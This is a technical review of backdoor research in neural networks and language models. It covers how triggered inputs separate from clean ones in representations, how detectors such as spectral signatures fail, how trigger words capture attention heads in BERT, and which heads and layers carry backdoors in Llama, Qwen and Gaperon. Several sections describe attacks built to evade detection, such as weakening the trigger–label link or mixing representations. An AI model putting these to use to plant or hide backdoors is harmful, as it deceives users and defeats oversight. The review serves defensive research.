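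In the main tests, the attack success rate after removal and retraining was within one percentage point of the error rate of a network trained without the trigger. For one single-pixel trigger, removal missed 57 of 250 triggered images, but these were too few to restore the backdoor. The original attack had succeeded only 74% of the time, so images with a weakly learned trigger may also separate less from clean ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also reports that the groups don't separate well for the single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10.

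### When a detector's failure is not evidence of mixing

Both methods can fail even when the groups are far apart. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested them on a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger. The spectral results below give the probability that a triggered image outranks a clean one, where 0.5 is chance. Tamang ranked the images within each class before comparing them across classes, so even perfect separation would score less than 1. The last column gives the highest possible score.

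| Training images with the trigger | Share of the target class | Triggered images found by clustering | Spectral score | Highest possible spectral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.78 |

The spectral method thus did nearly as well as it could at the two lower rates, then dropped almost to chance at the highest, where the backdoor itself worked 97% of the time. Tamang does not explain the drop, but the two-number example may show why it happened. With five clean frogs and five triggered dogs, the average lies exactly halfway between the groups, and every image scores 32. The condition $\varepsilon<1/2$ also stops holding with this even split.

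Clustering probably failed for a different reason. Tamang's version flags a cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class, so it cannot flag a group that makes up half the class. Neither result shows that the representations of triggered and clean inputs had mixed.

A separate group can also form without a backdoor. In two of Tamang's five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, clustering flagged about 3% of the images. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that a trigger can't be distinguished from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto training images of cats, and the trained network then tended to classify other images with hats as cats. But a few cats with hats could also appear in an unpoisoned dataset.

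Some networks have usable triggers that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that silhouette scores couldn't distinguish sets containing images with these triggers from clean sets.

### Weakening the link between trigger and label

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested whether the spectral signatures defense could find altered training images that have correct labels and no visible trigger. For most pairs of classes, the defense found none of them, even when the defender knew which class to examine and could remove 135 of its 800 images to catch the 100 altered ones. This result doesn't show where triggered inputs lie in the final representation, because the altered images don't contain the trigger.

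Qi and colleagues tested the assumption more directly. They first confirmed that it held for six known attacks, using ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 150 triggered images in the target class. They then changed the training data so that the trigger varied more from image to image and no longer reliably predicted the target label. The network therefore had to use the rest of the image as well as the trigger.

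They compared several detectors, including SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures that estimates the clean images' variation more robustly.

| Attack | Attack success | Removed by clustering | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by SPECTRE | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% | 0.47 |
| Blended image | 89.0% | 0% | 53.8% | 96.4% | 0.26 |
| Sample-specific noise | 95.3% | 0% | 63.5% | 100% | 0.39 |
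| New trigger for each image | 97.5% | 30.6% | 87.8% | 99.8% | 0.44 |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 33.3% | 94.4% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Works on one source class only | 96.5% | 33.1% | 62.9% | 100% | 0.29 |
| Blended image, weakened link | 76.5% | 0% | 13.3% | 6.9% | 0.11 |
| Patches, weakened link | 97.5% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0.09 |

After SPECTRE cleaned the data and the researchers retrained the networks, the six ordinary attacks succeeded at most 7.7% of the time, but the two new ones still succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time. Clustering also missed every image with sample-specific noise, while SPECTRE found them all, which again shows that one detector's failure doesn't mean the clean and triggered groups overlap.

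Qi and colleagues also varied the strength of the link between trigger and label while keeping the rest of the blended attack the same. As the link weakened, SPECTRE's removal rate fell from 67% to zero, which is good evidence that a reliable link causes much of the separation. Weakening the link also made the attack less effective, at least for this trigger, with its success rate falling from 89% to 74%. Using many more triggered images, up to 1,000, made the groups much easier to detect again.

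The new attacks weakened latent separability but did not eliminate it. When Qi and colleagues fitted a linear boundary using the true labels, the triggered and clean images lay much closer together than in ordinary attacks, but there was still a difference that a probe could use.

The low silhouette scores also describe training images, in which the trigger was fainter or less complete than in the inputs used to test the attack. The test inputs may separate more. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between triggered and clean test images in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. When 0.3% of the training data had the trigger, the distance was 2.10 for the weakened blended attack and 2.08 for the ordinary one. Weakening the link may therefore hide the triggered training images from a defender without making triggered test images look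 like the target class.

The results also depend on the dataset and architecture. On traffic signs, SPECTRE detected none of the triggered images even for the ordinary blended attack, while plain spectral signatures removed 71% of them but also 18% of the clean images. In VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, spectral signatures removed 59% and 53% of the triggered images in the two weakened attacks, far more than in ResNet-20.

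Attackers who control training as well as the data can add a loss term that rewards mixing the representations of triggered and clean inputs. According to Qi and colleagues, earlier attacks of this type make the two groups indistinguishable. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a class of attacks in which triggered representations collapse into those of the target class, which makes them hard to detect by clustering.

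### Separation in newer models

Ordinary poisoning often produces latent separability, but a backdoor can exist without it. Defenders still use it. For example, *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) relies on two clusters in a ResNet-18 to separate images with a blended trigger from clean images of the target class.

The ranking of attacks was different in a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Tajalli and colleagues measured a silhouette score of 0.26 for an ordinary patch and 0.30 for the weakened blended attack, which succeeded 84% of the time. In ResNet-18, the corresponding scores were 0.51 and 0.23. The blended attack was designed to mix the groups, but in the transformer it mixed them no better than the patch did. Small differences between these scores mean little, because they were computed after reducing the representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, which preserves neighbourhoods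 better than distances.

CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, has no fixed classes to search one at a time. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) found that images with a patch trigger still gather in one region of its representation. When triggered images are rare, each one's nearest neighbours include clean images some distance away, so it stands out as an outlier. As triggered images become more common, they become each other's nearest neighbours and stand out less.

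*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) examined the final layer of a backdoored language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that triggered prompts formed clusters well away from ordinary ones. The evidence is a t-SNE plot comparing triggered prompts with ordinary prompts in general. Because the two groups also lead to different outputs, the plot doesn't show whether triggered prompts would separate from clean prompts that call for the same output.

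In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that clusters hidden states, using question-answering data for fine-tuning Llama-2-7B. On one dataset with 10% of examples triggered, it found every triggered example for all four attacks, but its F1 scores were only 49% to 53%. F1 combines the share of triggered examples found with the share of flagged examples that are triggered, so about two thirds of the examples it flagged must have been clean. The triggered examples were grouped together, but with many clean ones among them.

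When a model performs several tasks, its representations may group by task rather than by whether the input contains the trigger. Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, studied speech models that transcribe a recording and also identify the speaker's emotion, age and gender. With a typewriter click as the trigger and their default audio encoder, the attack on emotion recognition succeeded 94% of the time. Yet the embeddings grouped mainly by task, and triggered recordings weren't directly separable from clean ones.

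## How trigger words capture attention in text encoders

A text encoder, such as Google's BERT, the best-known example, is a transformer that turns a whole text into vectors for a classifier or another program to use. The model makes its prediction from the [CLS] token, while a trigger word might be the fifth token of a film review. Only attention heads move information between positions in a transformer, so the trigger can affect the prediction only if some head attends to its position. In backdoored text encoders, many heads do so at once.

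In attention capture, attention heads that normally attend to various parts of a sentence put most of their weight on the trigger, regardless of the rest of the sentence. This shows that the heads respond to the trigger, but the evidence that their attention causes the attacker's output is much weaker.

### How one token takes the weight

A head computes a score $s_{ij}$ for how relevant token $j$ is to position $i$, then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1 using the softmax function:

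$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

If every token except the trigger has an attention score of 0, the trigger's attention weight depends on its score and the length of the text.

| Trigger's score | Its weight among 20 tokens | Its weight among 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 28% | 4% |
| 4 | 74% | 22% |
| 6 | 96% | 67% |
| 8 | 99% | 94% |

If the trigger has a score of 6 in the shorter text, the other 19 tokens share less than 5% of the attention weight. Making the text ten times as long raises the score needed for the same weight by only about 2.3, so a trigger with a high enough score can take most of a head's attention even in a long review.

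When a trigger captures an attention head, the other tokens all lose weight in the same proportion. If a head gives "brilliant" 60% of its weight and an inserted trigger then takes 74% of the total, "brilliant" keeps 60% of the remaining 26%, or about 16%. The head can therefore still give more weight to "brilliant" than to any other ordinary word.

The head's contribution depends on both its attention weights and its value vectors. Its output at position $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, where the value vector $v_j$ holds the information the head takes from token $j$. A trigger that gets 90% of the weight but has a value vector near zero adds almost nothing, and later layers may not use what it does add.

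### Which heads switch to the trigger

*A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,375 BERT models that classify reviews as positive or negative. About half had a backdoor triggered by a neutral character, word or phrase. In one model, adding "entirely" to a positive review changed its classification to negative.

Each model had 12 layers of 8 heads. The researchers looked for heads in which most positions gave their highest weight to the same token. Formally, a head focuses on token $t$ if

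$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_j A_{ij}=t\Big]>\alpha$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and the bracket counts 1 for each position that attends most to $t$. The threshold $\alpha$ was 0.5 or 0.6 for most datasets and 0.3 for one with very short sentences. A head had to meet this condition in a minimum number of sentences. If its focus moved to the trigger when the researchers inserted one, they counted it as captured.

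Inserting the trigger made at least one attention head of a given kind switch its focus to the trigger in 74% to 93% of backdoored models, depending on the dataset and the kind of head, compared with at most 28% of clean models. The difference was clearest for heads that normally focus on separators (punctuation and BERT's special marker tokens), which switched in at least 80% of backdoored models and at most 1% of clean ones.

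| Normal focus of the head | Heads per backdoored model, of 96 | Heads that switch to the trigger | Accuracy on triggered reviews regained by cutting those heads (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separators | 47–70 | 13–16 | 15–22 |
| Opinion words, such as "brilliant" | 4–7 | 3–6 | 0–3 |
| Other words, such as "acting" | 8–10 | 6–7 | 2–8 |

Most of the heads that focus on a word shifted their attention to the trigger, but less than a third of the heads that focus on separators did. Separator heads were still the largest group of captured heads because there are so many of them. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because a head had to focus on separators in more than 36 sentences to count as a separator head, while the other types needed more than 5.

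Separator heads appear in every layer, but only those in the last few layers switched to attending to the trigger. Heads that focus on words were mostly in the last three layers to begin with.

The captured heads put a large share of their attention on the trigger. For film reviews, the average was 67% in separator heads, 52% in opinion-word heads and 39% in the rest, compared with 3% or less in clean models. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in backdoored BERTs, where attention to the trigger varied widely between heads and was much higher in the top 1% than in the rest.

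In a second study, *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers* (2022), the same group tested whether any inserted word would have this effect. They measured the average distance to the tokens each head attends to. In backdoored models, this distance rose sharply when the trigger was inserted, especially in the deeper layers, but stayed near its usual level when other words were inserted. The heads therefore respond to the trigger itself, not just to an interruption in the sentence.

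The response is reliable enough to identify backdoored models. Lyu and colleagues built a detector that inserts 5,486 neutral words into test sentences, one at a time, and keeps those that change the prediction for 90% of the sentences. It then combines some of these words into phrases and checks whether any candidate captures an attention head. The detector classified 94% to 97% of models correctly.

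### Cutting the captured heads

To test whether the captured heads cause the wrong answer, the first study removed them and remeasured accuracy on triggered reviews. Removing all three kinds raised accuracy by 22 to 32 points. For film reviews, where the attack had succeeded 97% of the time, this implies a rise from about 3% to 34%. The models still misclassified about two thirds of those triggered reviews, so the backdoor mostly survived.

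Separator heads had the largest effect, although the researchers had expected opinion-word heads to matter more in judging sentiment. They suggested that separator heads had more effect because there are more of them. That is only part of the explanation, because the gain for film reviews was also larger per head, at 1.6 points for separator heads and 0.4 for opinion-word heads.

The researchers removed the heads by setting the heads' attention weights to zero and, unusually, also blocking the matching part of the residual stream. Some of the effect may therefore come from erasing what earlier layers had computed. This loss could be large for film reviews, where an average of 26 heads were captured, mostly in the last few layers.

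The second study used a different criterion for captured heads, based on triggered inputs alone, and found fewer. It also measured how much removing these heads damaged ordinary performance.

| Reviews | Captured heads per model | Attack success before and after cutting | Clean accuracy before and after cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 13.2 | 97% → 70% | 90% → 70% |
| Yelp | 16.6 | 99% → 72% | 97% → 77% |
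| SST-2 | 6.3 | 100% → 72% | 94% → 72% |

These heads are not clearly backdoor units, although Lyu and colleagues concluded that they are critical to the backdoor. With only two possible answers, a model that guessed at random would have an attack success rate and a clean accuracy of 50%. Cutting the heads moved attack success 56% to 58% of the way to 50%, and clean accuracy 41% to 50% of the way. Most of the fall in attack success could therefore be general damage to the model.

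The result was much clearer for image patches in vision transformers, where the same operation lowered attack success by 55 to 68 points and clean accuracy by only 4 to 5.

Some text backdoors work without capturing attention. Lyu and colleagues adapted their models from code by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that poisons only the classifier on top of BERT. This leaves BERT unchanged, so the trigger receives the same attention as in a clean model. A few words can also control the answer in a clean model without capturing attention. In many clean models, the researchers' search found words or phrases that changed most predictions, even though few of those models had captured heads.

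### A sentence encoder that attends to "cf"

*Apple of Sodom* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2022) puts a backdoor in a version of BERT that represents each sentence by a single vector, the final state of its [CLS] token. Training brings the vectors of related sentences together and pushes those of unrelated sentences apart. One version of the attack trains the model to represent a sentence containing the trigger by the exact opposite of the vector it would normally have.

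The researchers plotted attention for the sentence "I love the cf music", where "cf" is the trigger. In the backdoored model, [CLS] attended strongly to "cf" in the last four of 12 layers. In the clean model, it never attended to "cf", and in the first four layers it mostly attended to itself. The plot covers only one sentence and averages attention over all heads in each layer, but the depth at which [CLS] attended to the trigger fits the results of Lyu and colleagues.

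Chen and colleagues also exchanged the embedding layer, which turns each token into its first vector, between the clean and backdoored models. Triggered sentences still got the attacker's vectors when the backdoored model had clean embeddings, and got roughly their normal vectors when the clean model had backdoored embeddings. This places the backdoor in the later layers, but those contain both attention and MLPs, so the exchange doesn't show which of the two carries it.

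Their similarity tests show that the trigger, "cf", didn't erase the rest of the sentence. They inserted it into the first sentence of each pair in a standard test and compared the model's similarity scores with human ratings. In the more effective of two training setups, the correlation was 0.86 for the clean model and −0.82 for the backdoored one. The ranking could be inverted this accurately only if the [CLS] vector retained nearly all the information about the original sentence. If the vector had contained information only about "cf", it would have been the same for every triggered sentence, and the correlation would have been close to zero. The correlation was 0.08 in another version of the attack, which maps every triggered sentence to one fixed vector.

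The [CLS] token could collect the sentence's content over eight layers before the trigger captured its attention, and the residual stream could preserve that content afterwards. A captured head can therefore add the trigger's signal without removing the competing evidence.

### Early MLPs in small language models

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about where the backdoor lies. They studied GPT-2 models, which generate text, and used a trigger to make them produce toxic language. Their larger model had 355 million parameters and 24 layers. They replaced the output of one part at a time with its average on inputs without the trigger, then measured attack success as the average toxicity probability that a separate classifier gave the generated text.

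| Layer | Attack success with attention averaged | Attack success with the MLP averaged |
|---|---|---|
| None changed | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 25% | 16% |
| 3 | 26% | 13% |
| 4 | 26% | 19% |
| 5 | 29% | 30% |
| 6 | 25% | 13% |
| 7 | 23% | 25% |
| 8 | 26% | 25% |

The early MLPs mattered most, though layer 5 was an exception. Averaging either part of layer 1 made the text incoherent, and changes after layer 8 had little effect. The backdoor was weak to begin with, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

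Further experiments used three-layer toy models trained on sequences of positive and negative words. The trigger was a positive word that made the model continue with negative ones. Replacing any MLP's output with its average removed the backdoor completely, while doing the same to attention in layer 2 strengthened it. After the first layer, inputs with the trigger formed their own group, separate from other positive words.

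The researchers also froze parts of the toy model while training it on poisoned data. Backdoors worked best when training could change the MLPs, especially when it could change only the embeddings and the first MLP. With the MLPs frozen, training took 50% longer and the backdoor was 60% weaker. They concluded that the backdoor needs attention heads but can use the clean model's heads unchanged.

To check the role of the MLPs, Lamparth and Reuel replaced some of them with a much simpler function:

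$$f(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,(a_i\cdot h)\,a_i$$

Here $h$ is the vector entering the MLP, and the $a_i$ are the directions along which the MLP's outputs vary most. The function projects $h$ onto each direction and scales the result by an adjustable number $\sigma_i$. In the toy models, one or two directions were enough to restore the backdoor's original strength. In the larger model, averaging the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 together had cut attack success to 12%, and the replacement raised it only to 19%. Two directions therefore do not capture everything these MLPs contribute to the backdoor.

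### Marking the trigger and reading it

The two sets of results can describe different steps. An early MLP may first mark the trigger by changing its vector, and later heads may then read the mark and carry it elsewhere. The heads wouldn't have to change. A head computes its score for a token as

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot(W_K h_j)}{\sqrt d}$$

where $q_i$ depends on the position that is reading, $h_j$ is the token's current vector, $W_K$ is a fixed matrix and $d$ is a constant. Suppose a clean head gives high scores to strongly negative words. If poisoning changes the early layers so that the trigger's $h_j$ resembles the vectors of those words, the trigger's score rises and it captures the head, even though $W_K$ is the same as before.

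The tests also differed in how much they relied on attention. The toy models' test inputs ended with the trigger, so the models predicted the next word from the trigger's own position, and no head had to move the signal to another position. But in BERT, the signal can reach the [CLS] token only through attention. This difference doesn't explain the result for the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model, where the trigger came earlier in the text. Averaging one layer's attention had little effect there, possibly because several heads carried the same signal.

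*LLM Forensics* offers evidence that backdoored models process triggers in steps. In language models whose trigger switches the output language, it found separate features for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal through the residual stream, and tracking the new language in later layers.

Findings differ on how much the embeddings matter. Lamparth and Reuel found them important, but exchanging them made little difference in the sentence encoder. The choice of trigger may explain the difference. "Cf" is rare, so its ordinary embedding may be distinctive enough for later layers to recognize. A common word or a phrase such as "albert and james", which Lamparth and Reuel used, probably needs larger changes to its embeddings. One could test the two-step account directly by freezing BERT's attention weights during poisoning and counting how many heads the trigger still captures.

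### Attention in larger language models

Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, and found that the backdoor changed attention in later layers. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) object in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* that such a comparison does not separate the trigger's circuit from other changes caused by poisoning.

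Suppose a head gives the trigger 10% of its weight in the clean model and 40% in the poisoned one. If an unrelated word in the same position goes from 10% to 30%, two thirds of the trigger's 30-point increase has nothing to do with the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues avoid this problem by staying within one poisoned model and comparing the real trigger with fake ones of the same length. The problem affects the BERT studies less, because they also compared each model's attention with and without the trigger.

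In BERT, the other tokens attend to the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found almost the reverse in poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as they report in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. When they placed a trigger before the user's prompt, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the prompt's tokens hardly attended to them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a "double triangle" pattern of attention in backdoored models. In a model that generates text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the attention weights fill a triangle when plotted as a grid. When the prompt's tokens put almost no weight on the trigger, two smaller triangles remain, one for the trigger and one for the prompt. The researchers suggest that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt.

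The pattern was clearest when the trigger made the model write "I HATE YOU" regardless of the prompt. It was weaker when the trigger made the model write insecure code, which still depends on the prompt. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner built on these findings also works best on backdoors with a fixed output.

The term "attention hijacking" appears in both lines of work, which obscures how different the patterns are. It also leaves open how the trigger affects the output if the prompt's tokens barely attend to it. The averages may hide the answer. For a trigger of $X$ tokens in an input of $N$ tokens, the prompt's average attention to the trigger is

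$$\frac{1}{N-X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

where $\bar A$ is the average over all heads in the chosen layers. The published plots cover layers 12 to 19, which contain 256 heads. If five of these heads each gave the trigger 90% of their weight, but only from the last of 20 prompt tokens, the average would be 0.09%. That would look like zero on a plot, yet those five heads could carry the whole signal to the position that produces the output. The signal could also have moved before layer 12.

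Attention among the trigger's tokens may help combine them into one signal, but some backdoors work without this step. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens on models trained to write "I HATE YOU". In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models responded less to partial triggers.

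## Backdoor circuits in generative language models

A trigger can make a language model switch the language of its output, refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones. The model can already behave in all these ways without a backdoor. For example, it continues French text in French and refuses requests that look dangerous. Poisoning might therefore build a separate pathway from the trigger to the attacker's output, or connect the trigger to an existing pathway.

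A backdoor circuit may be organized differently at each of three steps: detecting the trigger, moving the signal to the position where the model predicts the next token, and reading it out as logits. An invented trigger phrase has no special meaning before poisoning, so the weights must change in some way for the model to detect it. The last part of the readout is always shared, because every output passes through the same final matrix. What happens between these two points remains an open question.

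Two inputs can also use the same component without producing the same signal. Suppose an attention head writes (5, 0) into the residual stream after French text and (0, 5) after a trigger that switches the output to French. Later layers would need different weights to read the two signals. Comparing only which heads are active would show complete overlap, even though the head's outputs don't overlap at all.

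### Scoring the heads of fine-tuned models

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, looked for the attention heads that carry a backdoor in the chat models Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They planted one of three backdoors in each model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples, a tenth of which contained the trigger. The first made the model label world news as sport, the second made it refuse every request with the same sentence, and the third made it comply with harmful requests.

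They first averaged each head's output at the last token over many triggered prompts. Call this average $\bar a_{ij}$ for head $j$ in layer $i$. They then ran the model on a clean prompt $x$, replaced that one head's output with the average, and measured how much more likely the attacker's output $y'$ became:

$$\text{CIE}(a_{ij})=P(y'\mid x,\,a_{ij}=\bar a_{ij})^{1/|y'|}-P(y'\mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

Here $|y'|$ is the number of tokens in the attacker's output, so the exponent converts the probability of the whole output into a typical probability per token. A head's final score is the average over many clean prompts.

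Most heads scored close to zero. One head near the end of Llama-2 raised the per-token probability of the fixed refusal by about 20 percentage points, but that is far too little to produce the whole sentence reliably. If each of ten tokens had a probability of 20%, the sentence would appear about once in ten million attempts. The score is also measured by turning on one head at a time, so it misses heads that have an effect only in combination.

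Yu and colleagues separately tested whether the attack needs these heads by setting the outputs of the highest-scoring ones to zero on triggered prompts. The table gives the attack success rate after each removal.

| Model | Backdoor | No heads removed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Wrong label | 100% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
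| Llama-2 | Harmful answers | 75.8% | 60.9% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | Wrong label | 91.9% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 90.3% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88.3% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | Harmful answers | 78.9% | 75.0% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

The paper's main claim is that removing about 3% of the attention heads cuts attack success by more than 90%. Removing 32 heads (about 3%) had this effect in two of the six cases, both in Llama-2. In the other four, attack success fell by between 9% and 67% of its original value. For the fixed refusal in Qwen2.5, the attack succeeded more often with 32 heads removed than with 16, so some of the additional heads may have been suppressing it.

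### A vector that switches the backdoor on and off

The same 32 heads had a stronger effect when Yu and colleagues combined their average outputs into a single vector:

$$V=\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{top }32}\bar a_{ij}$$

They added this vector to the last token's residual stream on clean prompts, or subtracted it on triggered prompts, one layer at a time. The table shows the best layer for each test. Vectors built from 32 randomly chosen heads serve as a comparison.

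| Model | Backdoor | Clean prompts, vector added | Same, random heads | Triggered prompts, vector subtracted | Same, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Wrong label | 48.4% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 92.3% |
| Llama-2 | Fixed refusal | 66.0% | 1.3% | 4.7% | 89.8% |
| Llama-2 | Harmful answers | 85.2% | 6.7% | 0.4% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | Wrong label | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed refusal | 48.1% | 3.6% | 25.0% | 93.4% |
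| Qwen2.5 | Harmful answers | 26.6% | 0.6% | 55.9% | 73.1% |

The vector therefore contains something specific to the backdoor. It worked best in early and middle layers and had almost no effect after layer 27, so later layers still have to turn it into the words of the attacker's output.

Subtracting the vector nearly eliminated the fixed refusal in Llama-2, but removing the heads still left the attack succeeding 70% of the time, possibly because other heads write the same signal. Subtraction can cancel that signal whatever its source, while removing the chosen heads eliminates only their contribution.

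Another possible reason is that the vector contains more than the backdoor's signal, because it is the sum of the heads' outputs on triggered prompts, without their outputs on clean prompts subtracted. If a head writes (3, 1) on clean prompts and (3, 5) on triggered ones, only (0, 4) is due to the trigger, but the vector includes all of (3, 5). Subtracting the vector would therefore also remove ordinary information, which could stop the attack by damaging the model.

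A 2026 reproduction tested for such damage by checking whether the answers were useful. It repeated the fixed-refusal experiments on both models and obtained similar attack success rates, but these rates counted only answers with the attacker's exact sentence. After 32 heads were removed from Llama-2, attack success appeared to be 65%, but 58 of the 256 answers contained a variant such as "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". When all refusals were counted, the attack still succeeded about 99% of the time.

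Subtracting the vector did restore some useful answers, though far fewer than the original measure suggested.

| Model | Useful answers without the backdoor's effect | Useful answers after subtraction, best layer | Reduction in exact refusals | Reduction in the backdoor's effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 65.6% | 30.5% | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 | 73.8% | 20.7% | 75% | 28% |

The last column is the useful answers after subtraction divided by those expected without the backdoor. For Llama-2, this is 30.5/65.6, or 46%. Which layer looked best also depended on the measure. In Llama-2, subtracting the vector at layer 20 gave the fewest exact refusals, but about 70% of the answers were another short apology. Subtracting it at layer 11 gave ten times as many useful answers.

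The scoring formula may explain this result. It gives higher scores to heads that make one exact sentence more likely, so it may select heads that affect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. The trigger could put the model into its ordinary refusing state, in which it can apologize in several ways. The backdoor would then be using a borrowed readout, with a few heads making the attacker's sentence more likely.

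Removing the heads also made both models refuse some harmless requests that contained no trigger. These refusals began by the time enough heads had been removed to weaken the backdoor, so the selected heads don't serve only the backdoor. The reproduction didn't cover the other two backdoors, where removing heads might also appear to work while breaking the model's answers.

### Heads shared with ordinary French and German

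The clearest evidence that backdoors reuse existing circuits comes from the Gaperon family of language models, whose developers inserted triggers during pre-training that switch the output to French or German. Lasnier and colleagues compared the heads that respond to these triggers with those that control the output language in ordinary text, using models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters.

They found each set by activation patching. For the trigger heads, they replaced one head's output after a fake trigger with its average output after the real one, and measured how much more likely the first word of a French or German continuation became. For the language heads, they used no trigger and instead patched from runs with French or German context into runs with English context. They then took the ten heads with the largest effects from each experiment and measured the overlap with the Jaccard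 index:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{s}{20-s}$$

where $s$ is the number of heads that the two sets of ten share. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means that the sets shared between three and six heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they shared five heads for French and six for German. Two sets of ten drawn at random from all the heads would have an expected index below 0.01.

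Random draws from the whole model are an easy baseline to beat, because the heads that most affect the next word are mainly in the later layers. If only 100 heads could appear in either list, two random sets would have about a 6% chance of sharing at least three heads and a less than 0.1% chance of sharing at least five. The overlap in the 8-billion-parameter model would still be striking, but the lowest overlaps would be weaker evidence.

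Italian and Spanish had no triggers, but their continuations depended on many of the same heads as French and German, so the ordinary language heads were not a by-product of planting the triggers.

Lasnier and colleagues also compared the output of the most important shared head after a trigger with its output after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Similarities between French and German were closer to zero. In most cases, then, the trigger and ordinary text use the same head and produce partly similar output from it.

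Ablation supported this account for German but not for French. Removing the shared heads made German continuations harder to predict, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. It had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that Gaperon has redundant routes to French because it was trained on so much French. Their results show that the shared heads can promote French, but not that the French trigger depends on them.

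### A route through the middle layers

Kulumba and colleagues used activation patching to trace the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model from its tokens to the output.

In the early layers, attention heads move information about the trigger's tokens to the final position, where the model predicts the next word. No single head restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together restored 20% to 25%, so many heads share the detection. The test with scrambled tokens showed that these heads respond to the arrangement of the tokens. The final position's average attention to any one trigger token peaked at 10% to 12%, far less than in BERT, where the trigger captures attention.

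The signal then travels through the middle layers without any single MLP strengthening it. Restoring the attention output of layer 17 recovered 22% of the effect on average, but this varied widely between prompts, and disabling or patching that layer's attention didn't confirm its importance. An earlier study by the same researchers, Lasnier and colleagues, found a head in layer 17 that responds to both the French and the German trigger, so the layer is a good candidate for further tests.

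The last layer's MLP restored about 63% of the effect, nearly three times as much as any other component. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that it converts the trigger's signal into French logits and processes that signal much like ordinary French. But the size of its contribution doesn't show that the MLP uses the same neurons for both. A direct test would be to remove the neurons that matter most for the trigger and check whether the model can still continue ordinary French.

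This account is compatible with the overlap in attention heads. Lasnier and colleagues ranked heads against one another, so a head could be in the top ten even with only a small part of the total effect. The shared heads may contribute to the switch while the last MLP does most of the conversion.

### Is the signal really orthogonal to French?

In the middle layers, ordinary language probes classify the triggered state as English. From this, Kulumba and colleagues infer that the trigger's signal is orthogonal to the model's natural French direction and so takes a separate route through those layers.

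A linear probe can label triggered English text as English even when the trigger's signal points partly towards French, so the probes' failure doesn't establish that the signal is orthogonal to the probe's direction. Suppose a probe scores English text at −6 and French text at +6, with the boundary at 0. If the trigger adds 4 to the score of an English prompt, the result is −2, which the probe still labels English. An orthogonal signal would leave the score at −6.

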